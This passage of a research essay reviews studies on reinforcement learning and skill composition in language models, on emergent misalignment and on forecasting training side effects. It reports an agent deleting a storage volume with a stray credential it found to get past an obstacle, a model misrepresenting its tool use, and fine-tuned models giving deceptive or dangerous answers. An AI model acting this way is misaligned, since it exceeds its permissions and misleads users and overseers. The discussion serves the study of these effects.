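Du and colleagues also found that most of the activity patterns RL had strengthened in this model concerned layout, such as the breaks between steps. When they added these patterns to the pre-RL model, it gave correct and properly wrapped answers 19.2 per cent of the time, slightly more than the RL-trained version. In another comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on school problems from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76 per cent it reached through RL. On harder problems, the examples brought it only to 45.2 per cent, against 61.4 per cent after RL. Longer training also improved more than the layout, as correct answers in any format rose from 30 to 40.8 per cent after 2,000 further steps.

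If RL mostly selects, its effect might depend on a small number of choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by having two models jointly answer 120 AIME problems. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote each answer except where its most probable next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, which then supplied the token. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions. The base model alone was right on 10 per cent of attempts, the mixture on 18.4 per cent and the RL-trained model on 19.3 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2 per cent.

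This result fits Turing's point about the importance of choosing which rule to apply next. The base model could write nearly every line of a good solution, but was poor at choosing the next step. Each borrowed token changed what the base model wrote afterwards, and the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, so writing 96 per cent of the tokens does not mean that the base model already had 96 per cent of the *solution*. When the researchers followed the same rule but used the base model's own most probable token instead of a borrowed one, the score reached only 14.7 per cent. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from what the RL-trained model chose.

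### Evidence that RL moves the boundary

Mathematics problems of this kind can be solved without interacting with the outside world, but an agent that uses tools has to act on the results they return. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* whether RL does more for such an agent. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and trained it on 200 questions. Some of the test questions clearly required composition, because they took two searches and the agent needed the first result to write the second query. To find the nationality of a film's director, for instance, it must first find out who directed the film and then search for that person.

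Each model had 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The starting model solved 77 questions and the RL-trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. On a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse, averaging 33.5 per cent against the starting model's 36.3 per cent, and it moved ahead only as the number of attempts grew. We would expect the opposite if RL had only made existing successes more reliable.

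The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If each of the six questions that only one of the two models got right had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22 per cent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that involved no searching and were not used in the training, three answers went from wrong to right after training and three went from right to wrong, which gives some idea of how many results change by luck. The starting model's makers had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model and may have learned to chain searches during that earlier training.

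In the five gained questions, the starting model usually made a sensible first search and found the name it needed, but then failed to use that name properly in the next query. For example, it reworded the first question or picked out the wrong name. The trained model began with nearly the same search but then used the name correctly. Zhai and colleagues also trained the starting model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions, and it then solved only 73 of the 100 test questions. They describe RL's effect as reweighting, because it made the more successful existing strategies more common, but they also call it an expansion of what the agent can do. The two descriptions are compatible if "can do" means "does at least once in 64 attempts".

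The string-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they could check every step the network wrote. Their artificial language had 20 letters, each of which could expand into certain strings. The network first learned from long chains of random expansions and contractions. It then had to reduce a string to a single letter, and RL rewarded it for ending on the right letter, whether or not its steps were valid. It could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it needed shortcuts.

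The rules allowed "ae" to contract to "c" and "bc" to contract to "a", so the string "bae" contracts to "bc" and then to "a". The network learned a shortcut straight from "bae" to "a". It also learned to apply two unconnected rules in one step. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and the merged contractions had overtaken the ordinary ones by about 12,500.

The pretrained network had 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, 16 at each of five levels of difficulty. It solved 62.5 per cent of the problems at the easiest level, about 19 per cent at the next, 6 per cent at the middle one and none at the two hardest. After RL, the network solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

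Training the network to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because it also copied invalid steps that happened to lead to the right letter. RL also learned from failures, making steps less likely if they appeared more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. Invalid shortcuts therefore stayed rare with RL, even though the reward did not rule them out.

RL still depended on what the network had already learned. When the original data contained few runs of consecutive contractions, RL produced few valid shortcuts, even if contractions were just as common overall. Experiments that train models on separate or combined skills test this dependence more directly.

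The same researchers repeated the experiment with a much larger pretrained model, Qwen3-4B. They taught it to simplify logical circuits one gate at a time, using unfamiliar symbols so that it could not just recall textbook rules. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four harder levels. It also correctly used a shortcut that its training had neither shown nor required, in seven of the nine circuits where the researchers looked for it. The shortcut replaces "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" with "X", since the part in brackets can never be true. The pretraining data probably included this fact in ordinary notation, so this experiment rules out earlier learning less well than the one with the artificial language.

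The pretrained network could already apply the two rules in turn, so the individual steps were not new. With a limit of 5,000 tokens instead of 256, it might have solved the hardest problems without any shortcut, and one could argue that both models only learned to write more briefly. But an agent always works within some limit on time or money, and a method that fits the limit can let it do things it could not do in practice before. The models also had to learn which steps they could safely merge, and they learned this from a reward based only on the final answer.

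### What "already there" can mean

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition puts almost every problem inside the boundary, because the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model has some chance of producing any text that fits within the length limit. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. A program that typed at random from a set of 64 characters would write a given 100-character line of code once in 2⁶⁰⁰ attempts on average, but nobody would say it already knew how to write that line.

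RL cannot increase a probability of zero, as Fang Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2025, but the probabilities are hardly ever zero. A more serious limit is that RL can reward only what the model produces in training. Suppose a solution needs five unusual choices in a row, and the base model makes each with a chance of 1 in 100. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts, so RL is very unlikely ever to reward it directly. But training on easier problems may reward each choice separately. If RL raises the chance of each to 90 per cent, the model will produce the whole solution 59 per cent of the time. It is reasonable to say that RL selected each of the choices and created the ability to make all five together.

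Turing's way of counting rewards suggests a scale for how far a solution is from the base model, so we don't have to class it as either "already there" or "new". A solution that appears once in 64 attempts is six yes-or-no answers away, since 64 is 2⁶. One that appears once in 1,024 attempts is ten answers away, and one that appears once in 10 billion is about 33. The random typist's line of code is 600 answers away. The school problems that Du and colleagues studied were typically about two answers away, while the hardest string-rewriting problems were probably more than ten. The dispute over whether RL selects or creates is partly about where to draw a line on this scale, and no experiment can settle where it belongs.

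A pass@k test also depends on a checker, a person or program that recognises which of the 64 attempts is right. Agents at work seldom have this help, and the PocketOS agent had no second attempt once it had deleted the volume. For most users, the first attempt is the one that matters. If RL raises the frequency of an action from once in 10,000 attempts to once in ten, the people who chose the reward have made a large difference, even though the base model could already produce the action. They may not have intended this difference or known about it.

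The answer also depends on how specifically we describe the combination. Zhai and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the RL-trained agent's sequences of search queries never appeared in the starting model's attempts at the same question. But the starting model itself produced about 40 different sequences in 64 attempts, so a fresh set of its own attempts would also have contained many new ones. The PocketOS deletion was certainly new if we include the particular token and volume in the description. If we describe it more generally, as using a stray credential to get past an obstacle, it was probably not new, because people have long written about doing this and Anthropic had already seen the same model do it.

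Even if a base model produces a combination on every attempt, its designers may have set that combination only in the sense that they caused it. If the combination comes from a page that someone wrote, the writer specified it, not the developers who collected the page.

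## Whether the ability to combine skills is itself trained

Developers who reward a coding agent for finishing long jobs also reward it for using the result of one step in the next. If agents combine their skills only after training of this kind, designers have set the general ability to combine skills, even if they haven't chosen any particular combination. Several research groups have tested whether models need such training, mostly by teaching them skills one at a time and then giving them problems that require several.

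### Practising operations one at a time

The most direct comparison comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They represent a task as a dependency graph, in which each point is one use of a skill and each arrow means that a step needs the output of an earlier one. Their running example is a binary search tree, which stores smaller numbers to the left of a given number and larger ones to the right. To build a tree from 1, 2 and 3, the model inserts 1 at the top, then 2 to the right of 1, then 3 to the right of 2. Each insertion after the first needs the tree that the previous one produced, so the graph is a line of three insertions joined by two arrows.

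He and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. In a single-skill chain, such as these three insertions, the model repeats one skill, carries each result forward, and has to stay correct for longer as the chain grows. In a multi-skill chain, it also has to switch between skills, for example by inserting some numbers and deleting others. In a branch-merge graph, the task splits into parts that the model works out separately and then joins.

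Suppose the model has to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in the list −5, 3, 4, −2 by splitting it in half. The largest sum is 3 within the left half and 4 within the right, but the answer is 7, from the two numbers on either side of the split. To find it, the model needs the largest sum in each half that includes the number next to the split, and it must retain the left half's results while working through the right. The branching task that He and colleagues set requires a tree of such results.

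Researchers used RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model. One copy was trained on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0. Another was trained on sequences, such as making that insertion, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1. Both were rewarded only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths from 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths up to 30.

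The copy that practised sequences got much better at them, and did about as well on single operations as the copy that practised only those. The single-operation copy often improved at single operations but gained little on sequences. When the sequences mixed insertions and deletions, it did hardly better than the original model, and tests on two models from other developers gave the same result. The gap was widest on the branching task. Every copy could do the separate operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the copy that had practised only those soon fell to nearly zero on whole trees as the lists grew longer. The copy that had practised whole trees did far better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply.

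Part of this gap may come from the training method, which compares several attempts at the same exercise and favours the better ones. A model therefore learns almost nothing from an exercise it always gets right. The original model could already do nearly all the separate branching operations, so practising them can hardly have changed it. The branching result is good evidence that nearly perfect separate skills are not enough, but weaker evidence about what practising them achieves. On the easier tasks, the two copies also had different amounts of practice, because they trained for the same number of rounds but each sequence contained several operations.

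He and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the way errors accumulate and by the unfamiliar situations that a sequence can lead to. They bring the two together in one formula:

P(failure on a sequence) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single operations, and C measures how well the exercises cover the situations that arise in sequences. To get C, we divide the expected number of times each situation comes up in a sequence by its share of the exercises, and take the largest result.

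If the exercises match a sequence of 30 steps perfectly, C is 30. A model that gets 1 per cent of single operations wrong could then fail up to 30 per cent of such sequences, and would fail about 26 per cent if its errors were independent. But C can be much larger. For example, deleting a number from a very lopsided tree might make up one exercise in a thousand but come up once in every long task. A model that always gets this wrong and everything else right will be right on 99.9 per cent of the exercises and fail every long task. With branching, two branches may be ready at the same time, and the model has to choose which to work on. Single operations never involve that choice, so even perfect accuracy on them doesn't guarantee that the model can complete a branching task.

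Going from sequences to single operations is easier because every sequence begins with a single operation. If a wrong first step always spoils the result, a model that completes 90 per cent of sequences can get at most 10 per cent of first steps wrong. These formulas only set limits on how often a model can fail, so they don't predict how any particular model will do. They do explain why practising single operations doesn't guarantee success at sequences.

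He and colleagues also ran a small test with tool calls, which are closer to an agent's work. Training on requests that needed one function call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, while training on several prepared it for both. However, the model had to write all the calls at once, as when a user asks about the weather in several cities, so no call could use the result of another. The test therefore gives little evidence about composition.

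### Results that seem to conflict

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that it can if the exercises require combining. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that it could not unless the model had already seen some composed examples. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models became good at each skill but usually failed at problems that needed two together. But Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model working on a number puzzle used solution structures that its RL exercises had left out. Xin Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, joined mathematics problems in pairs for training and saw gains on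 problems joined in threes.

| Experiment | What the model had to combine | Model | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Operations on lists, trees and similar structures | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with two others for mixed chains | RL on single operations or on sequences | Practice on sequences helped with both; practice on single operations helped little with sequences |
| Yuan and colleagues | Functions that alter a string of letters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Worked solutions for single functions, then RL on single functions or pairs | On groups of three, about 30% correct after RL on pairs and nearly 0% after RL on single functions |
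| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Arithmetic problems in unfamiliar symbols | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Worked solutions with or without two-part problems, then RL on three to five parts | Large gains with two-part examples, none without |
| Sun and colleagues | Two mathematical skills in one problem | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on each skill separately | Strong gains on separate skills, little on combined ones |
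| Park and colleagues | Arithmetic operations in a number puzzle | Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL on puzzles with three or four numbers, leaving out one family of solutions | The model came to use the missing solutions correctly |
| *Composition-RL* | Mathematics problems in which one answer feeds the next | Four models, from 4 to 30 billion weights | RL with or without paired problems | On groups of three, 69% against 40% for the smallest model and 78% against 58% for the largest |

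The sharpest disagreement is between Yuan's group and Krishnamurthy's. Yuan and colleagues gave their model 25 functions with meaningless names such as func_16. One removes vowels and another doubles every letter, so applying them in turn changes "nar" to "nr" and then to "nnrr". The model first learned what each function does from worked solutions. The researchers then used RL on some functions, singly or in pairs, and tested the model on combinations of the others. RL on single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90 per cent, but most attempts at pairs still failed. After RL on pairs, the model also improved at combinations of four, from about 1 to 15 per cent.

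The model's mistakes also show that practising pairs taught it to recognise and follow the instruction to combine functions. Before that practice, it ignored the instruction in more than half of its answers to problems with three functions, and in most of the rest it misread how the functions fitted together. Afterwards, it never ignored the instruction, and most of its remaining mistakes were slips in applying a single function.

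Krishnamurthy and colleagues used arithmetic with only eleven numbers and scrambled their symbols in each problem so that the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. They trained one version of the model on one-part problems and another on both one-part and two-part problems, in which the second part used the answer to the first. They then trained both versions with RL on problems with three to five parts. Only the version that had seen two-part problems improved, although both had learned the separate skills. The researchers describe this result as "in tension" with Yuan's.

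### What each model could already do

The two results may differ because of how often each model produced correct combinations for RL to reward. Even before RL, Yuan's model solved many pairs when it had enough attempts. Krishnamurthy's model was trained with RL only on problems with three or more parts. If it hardly ever solved these properly, many of its early rewards may have gone to lucky guesses, since a random answer is right one time in eleven. An experiment that began RL with two-part problems would test this explanation.

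The models also differed in what they had learned from pretraining. Yuan's functions had unfamiliar names, but the prompts showed them as nested computer code, which is common in the text that language models learn from. So although the researchers had shown their model no combinations of these functions, it had probably seen many combinations of others. Krishnamurthy's smaller model may have learned less in pretraining. It was also trained on a set of 2,048 worked solutions up to twenty times, which may have made it stick to the single-problem layout when the set contained no other layouts.

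Sun and colleagues deliberately left out every training problem that needed both skills. Yuan's group suggests that the model did not get better at combining skills because this training gave it no incentive to combine them. Practice on single operations in He's experiment, and on single functions in Yuan's own, also failed to improve combining, which supports this explanation.

But Sun's test problems were also harder in another way. In one example, the model trains on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and on finding the real roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of these polynomials:

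x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The first polynomial's only real root is 1, and the second's are 2 and −2, so a model that compared all the real roots would wrongly conclude that the polynomials have no common factor. It needs to factor the polynomials or extend the method for integers to them, and both require more than using the two practised skills in turn. Some of the failures may therefore come from a missing idea rather than an inability to combine skills.

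In the *Composition-RL* experiments, the models could combine problems before training on pairs, and that training made them more reliable at it. Models given RL only on ordinary problems still solved between 40 and 70 per cent of the groups of three combined problems, presumably because a hard mathematics problem already takes several steps that depend on one another.

Most of these results fit the pattern that RL improves a model's ability to combine skills if the exercises require combining them and the model already gets some of the exercises right. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used different models and tasks. The comparison by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is the best evidence that preparation matters, because they changed the preparation and kept the later RL problems the same.

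A model may not learn to combine skills from composed examples alone. Yuan and colleagues' model reached only 15 per cent on pairs when trained to imitate its own correct solutions to pairs, against 64 per cent with RL. He and colleagues likewise found that imitating worked solutions helped with sequences of familiar length but much less with longer ones. But imitation can work for other tasks. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Haoyu Zhao and colleagues trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three writing skills, as in Skill-Mix, and the models got better at combining four or five.

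Designers can train a model to combine skills without intending to. For example, a developer who rewards correct answers to hard mathematics problems may be thinking only about mathematics. The people who wrote the pretraining text also contributed, because it contains many programs and arguments in which one step depends on another.

### Knowing when to combine

In most of these experiments, as in Skill-Mix, the problem states what to combine. Yuan's prompts name the functions and their order, and He's sequences list the operations. Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used, is closer to a coding agent's work because the player isn't told which operations to use. The player gets several numbers and a target, and must reach the target by arithmetic, using each number once. For example, 8, 2 and 3 make 7 because 8 ÷ 2 + 3 = 7.

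Park and colleagues describe each solution by its structure. They removed one structure, A ÷ B + C, from the training puzzles, along with all the four-number structures that extend it, and trained the model on the rest. The model began to produce the missing three-number structure, then the four-number ones, and it learned to use them for the right puzzles.

The original model could already write all of these structures, but it almost never wrote one for a puzzle that the structure solved, even when the researchers gave it 512 times as many attempts as it had in training. It could not tell when a structure would work. RL taught it to do so for structures that appeared in none of the exercises, which is strong evidence that practice at combining skills can carry over to combinations the designers left out. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports a related finding, that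 the success of models learning from examples in a prompt depends heavily on recognising that a task is composite and matching each skill to the right step.

Another of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments separates knowing a method from knowing when to use it. In their arithmetic problems, a model had to find either the result of a series of operations or the unknown number at the start. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem and working backwards suits the second. A model trained on both methods, each applied at random to both kinds, got 47 per cent of the harder problems right before RL and 95.7 per cent after it, mainly because it learned when to use each method. A model trained only on the forward method went from 57 to 58.3 per cent, and RL did not teach it to work backwards.

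The ability to combine skills can also carry over from one kind of task to another. Yuan and colleagues taught a model their string functions and the basic skills for Countdown, then gave it RL on the string functions alone. When this RL included pairs of functions, the model's accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17 to 35 per cent. RL on single functions raised it only to about 20 per cent. A model that had practised pairs but had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The ability seems fairly general, but the model must also have the basic skills that the new task requires. He's group similarly found only modest gains on tasks that called for skills outside the training.

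The ability is also uneven. Park's models had more trouble with structures that put the complicated part last. One of these is A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), which solves a well-known puzzle:

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

A model that writes this answer from left to right has to write that 8 is being divided before it has written the divisor. When the smallest model used division to join one number to a group of three in this way, it was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when it divided one pair of numbers by another. The largest model was right 80 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively. Supervised training on the same puzzle produced a different order of difficulty, so the unevenness seems to depend partly on the training method. Designers who use RL to teach a model to combine skills may therefore make some combinations more likely than others without choosing which.

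### When a program holds the parts together

So far the model has combined the skills itself, in one continuous piece of text. Some recent systems move part of this work into the harness, the program that surrounds a model and runs its commands. An ordinary harness adds the result of each step to a record and gives the model the whole record before the next step. As the record grows, it resembles the model's training data less. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness that avoids this by keeping long texts in storage outside the model.

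In this harness, a main model writes a short program that cuts the stored text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate language model call with a simple question, and combines the answers. For example, the program can count how many of several thousand questions are about places by asking for labels on a few questions at a time and then tallying the labels. Each call gets a short, familiar prompt, even if the whole task is much longer than any in training.

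Zhang and colleagues used RL to train only the main model's part of this process, on short tasks, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its training scores. The same language model without the harness also learned the short tasks, but improved much less on the long ones. A method could also carry over to a different subject. For example, practice in sorting questions by type helped with detecting spam.

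In such a system, people, models and the computer each do part of the combining. The people who built the harness made it possible for a program to call a model, but the main model wrote the program that specified what each call was for. The computer then passed results from one call to the next as the program directed, and the calls that labelled the pieces needed no information about the whole task. Anyone can read the combination in the code, but no person specified it, as engineers would have done if they had written the same program themselves.

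In a later experiment, the training specified much more. RL on the short tasks had carried over only weakly to eight sets of harder ones, where the stronger of two models improved from an average score of 46.1 to 48.5. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model from Anthropic, to study each kind of task, devise a program that would solve it, and build artificial exercises that the same sort of program would solve. After imitating solutions based on these programs, the stronger model averaged 58.5 on the real tasks and called on other models in 97 per cent of its runs, up from 43 per cent. The researchers had decided that it should learn a method for each kind of task, and Claude supplied the methods.

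Even with this harness, the model did not combine everything it had learned equally well. Zhang and colleagues linked four tasks that it could do separately, so that it had to solve each one to receive the next. It completed all four 55 per cent of the time. It could already pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, but a hint to do so reduced its success rate to 47 per cent. Training on examples of how to do so raised the rate to 78 per cent.

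### An ability and its uses

The experiments support part of the argument from design choices. Designers train agents to combine skills, either deliberately or as a side effect of rewarding long tasks, and many combinations would not occur without that training. Designers therefore help cause those combinations, and they often intend the agent to have a general ability to combine skills. They usually want it to use that ability in ways they have not thought of, because an agent that could only repeat the combinations it practiced in training would be of little use on a new job.

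But setting an agent's ability to combine skills is different from setting which combinations it makes. Someone who teaches a foreign language gives a student the means to produce countless sentences without choosing any of them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) adapted Yuan's task and trained a starting model on all 441 ordered pairs of 21 string functions. Later problems used four or five functions in a row, which allows 194,481 possible chains of four and more than four million chains of five. Training on every pair prepares a model for all of these chains but does not single out any of them.

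In the string task, the person who writes the problem picks the chain. When an agent receives only a goal, there may be no one who picks the chain. The skills it combines then depend on the goal, what it finds as it works and the tendencies it acquired in training. For example, the PocketOS agent's training had probably inclined it to keep looking for a way past an obstacle.

A defender of the design argument can reply that such an inclination is more than a neutral ability, and sometimes this is a strong reply. The narrower the range of combinations that training rewards, the closer the designers come to setting the combination itself, even if they never wrote it down. Suppose a company trained an agent only on tasks in which a login fails and a spare key lies in a nearby file. The agent would learn to look for spare keys, and the company could hardly say that it had set only a general ability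 to combine searching with logging in. If the company instead used many thousands of varied programming tasks, looking for a key would be one of many things the agent might try.

The makers of the model in the PocketOS agent may well have trained it to get past obstacles by combining whatever means it had. That would not mean they set its use of a domain token to delete a volume. Showing that would require evidence that something in the training favoured this combination over the other things the agent could have tried, such as stopping to ask for the right password.

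## Whether designers can foresee or trace an unexpected combination

People can look for such evidence before or after an agent acts. Beforehand, its designers can try to predict what its training will lead it to do. Afterward, investigators can start from the act and look for whatever in the training made it likely. Either search can succeed where the other fails. A geologist can find the fault that caused an earthquake even if nobody could have predicted its date, and a fire insurer can predict how many houses will burn next year without being able to say what started a particular fire. Tracing an output means finding the training data it depended on. This is narrower than the tracing philosophers do when they follow a drunk driver's responsibility back to his decision to drink, where they are looking for a choice to blame.

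An insurer can predict a kind of event, such as house fires, and how often it will happen, but not which houses will burn. Experiments mostly support Matthias's claim that makers cannot predict a learning machine's particular acts, but results are more mixed on whether they can predict kinds of act.

### Surprises in a game of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used RL to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders gained a point at each moment when they were all out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them so that the other team could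 not move them. An agent lost ten points for straying too far outside the area, but it earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
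| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy, and they write that they "were surprised" when the seekers began riding boxes. Riding combines climbing, grabbing and moving. It works because the researchers had let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground, so when an agent on top of a box grabs it and pushes, both move. In Delacroix's terms, this surprise was largely trivial, because the researchers could have worked out the trick from rules they had written.

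The OpenAI researchers who trained agents to play hide-and-seek had grounds for expecting a surprise of this kind. Their paper cites a collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution that Joel Lehman and colleagues had published the year before, and their own agents also exploited small errors in the simulated physics. Someone who knew of such cases could have predicted that the agents would find a loophole somewhere in several hundred million games, but not that they would ride boxes.

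Anyone who had watched one training run could easily predict box riding in the next. Agents went through the same stages in three separate runs, provided the researchers varied the layout enough from game to game. Baker and colleagues also came to think that this game would probably not produce a seventh strategy.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The researchers could read the rule that allowed box riding. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered a change in a language model that nobody could have inferred from any rule. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical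 advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

How often the answers were misaligned depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 20 per cent were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide because nobody chose those questions for their results.

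Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same insecure code produced little of this effect when the user said the code was for teaching, so the apparent reason for the flaws seemed to matter more than the flaws themselves. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that the second control was less conclusive than it seemed. GPT-4.1, a later model, had seemed harmless after training on the educational version, but it gave misaligned answers when a question also mentioned an educational purpose.

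Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but they found it consistently in only two of twelve models with public weights, both with more than 200 billion weights. A developer who tried the data on a small model first could easily have concluded that the data was safe. The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping earlier and still kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill they were teaching.

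Researchers disagree about why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, think the training strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that seem to represent such characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also produced broad misalignment. A reward is a single number, which by Turing's way of counting carries very little information, so the model probably did not have to learn a malicious character from nothing.

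*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment on a model of 14 billion weights. After further training on a narrow behaviour, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned. Keeping a pre-existing structure in the model blocked throughout this training reduced that share to zero. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the structure may do more than represent a character.

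Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject talk of personas. They measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on each test question and its activity on the harmful training data. The shorter the distance, the more malicious the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect. Their measure can help a developer guess where a model will misbehave, but they tested it only on data already known to cause misalignment, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a new dataset will do so.

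On either explanation, people who intended to teach one bad habit produced a much broader disposition. Emergent misalignment affects which combinations of skills an agent will choose, though it is not a combination of skills itself. An agent's tendency to deceive, or to take whatever it can reach, may come from training exercises that seem unrelated to the job where the tendency appears.

### Predicting the effects of training

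If the effects of training are regular, someone might predict them by reading the training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with more than 5,000 questions. For each question, forecasters saw a model, a small training set and a type of failure, such as flattery or deception, and estimated the probability that the training would make the failure clearly more common. The researchers scored forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

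Leading language models that read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. People may not do better, since *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that human annotators also failed to predict unintended effects of this kind. Chen and colleagues reached 0.80 with a more elaborate system. One AI model searched the dataset and described anything that looked corrupting, and another rated how strongly and how broadly the data pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula combined those ratings with the existing tendencies of the model being trained and with how often each failure had appeared in earlier training runs. Reading the data was much more useful when the forecaster also had a record of past outcomes. All of these tests used training sets of about 1,000 examples and multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the conditions an agent works in.

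Designers can also forecast side effects by trying the same training on other models. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards each of 24 traits and measured what happened to the other 23. The side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the other two. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, which had not seen the results, correlated with the side effects at only about 0.35. Some side effects were odd. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests and less caring towards users, the reverse of what human psychology would suggest.

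Developers can also simulate a model's use before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds that involve forbidden content, such as sexual material, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an older set of difficult test prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each kind would be as common as in the previous model.

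Its worst prediction was for an unexpected tool use that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2. They knew what to look for and were still wrong by a factor of 21, mainly because their simulated tools and settings did not match the real ones. For coding agents, they later had a language model imitate the tools, using a copy of the user's code. Another model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones, so this source of error may shrink.

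Testing before release is least useful for catching rare acts. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. After release, people may have that many conversations with a popular product in a day.

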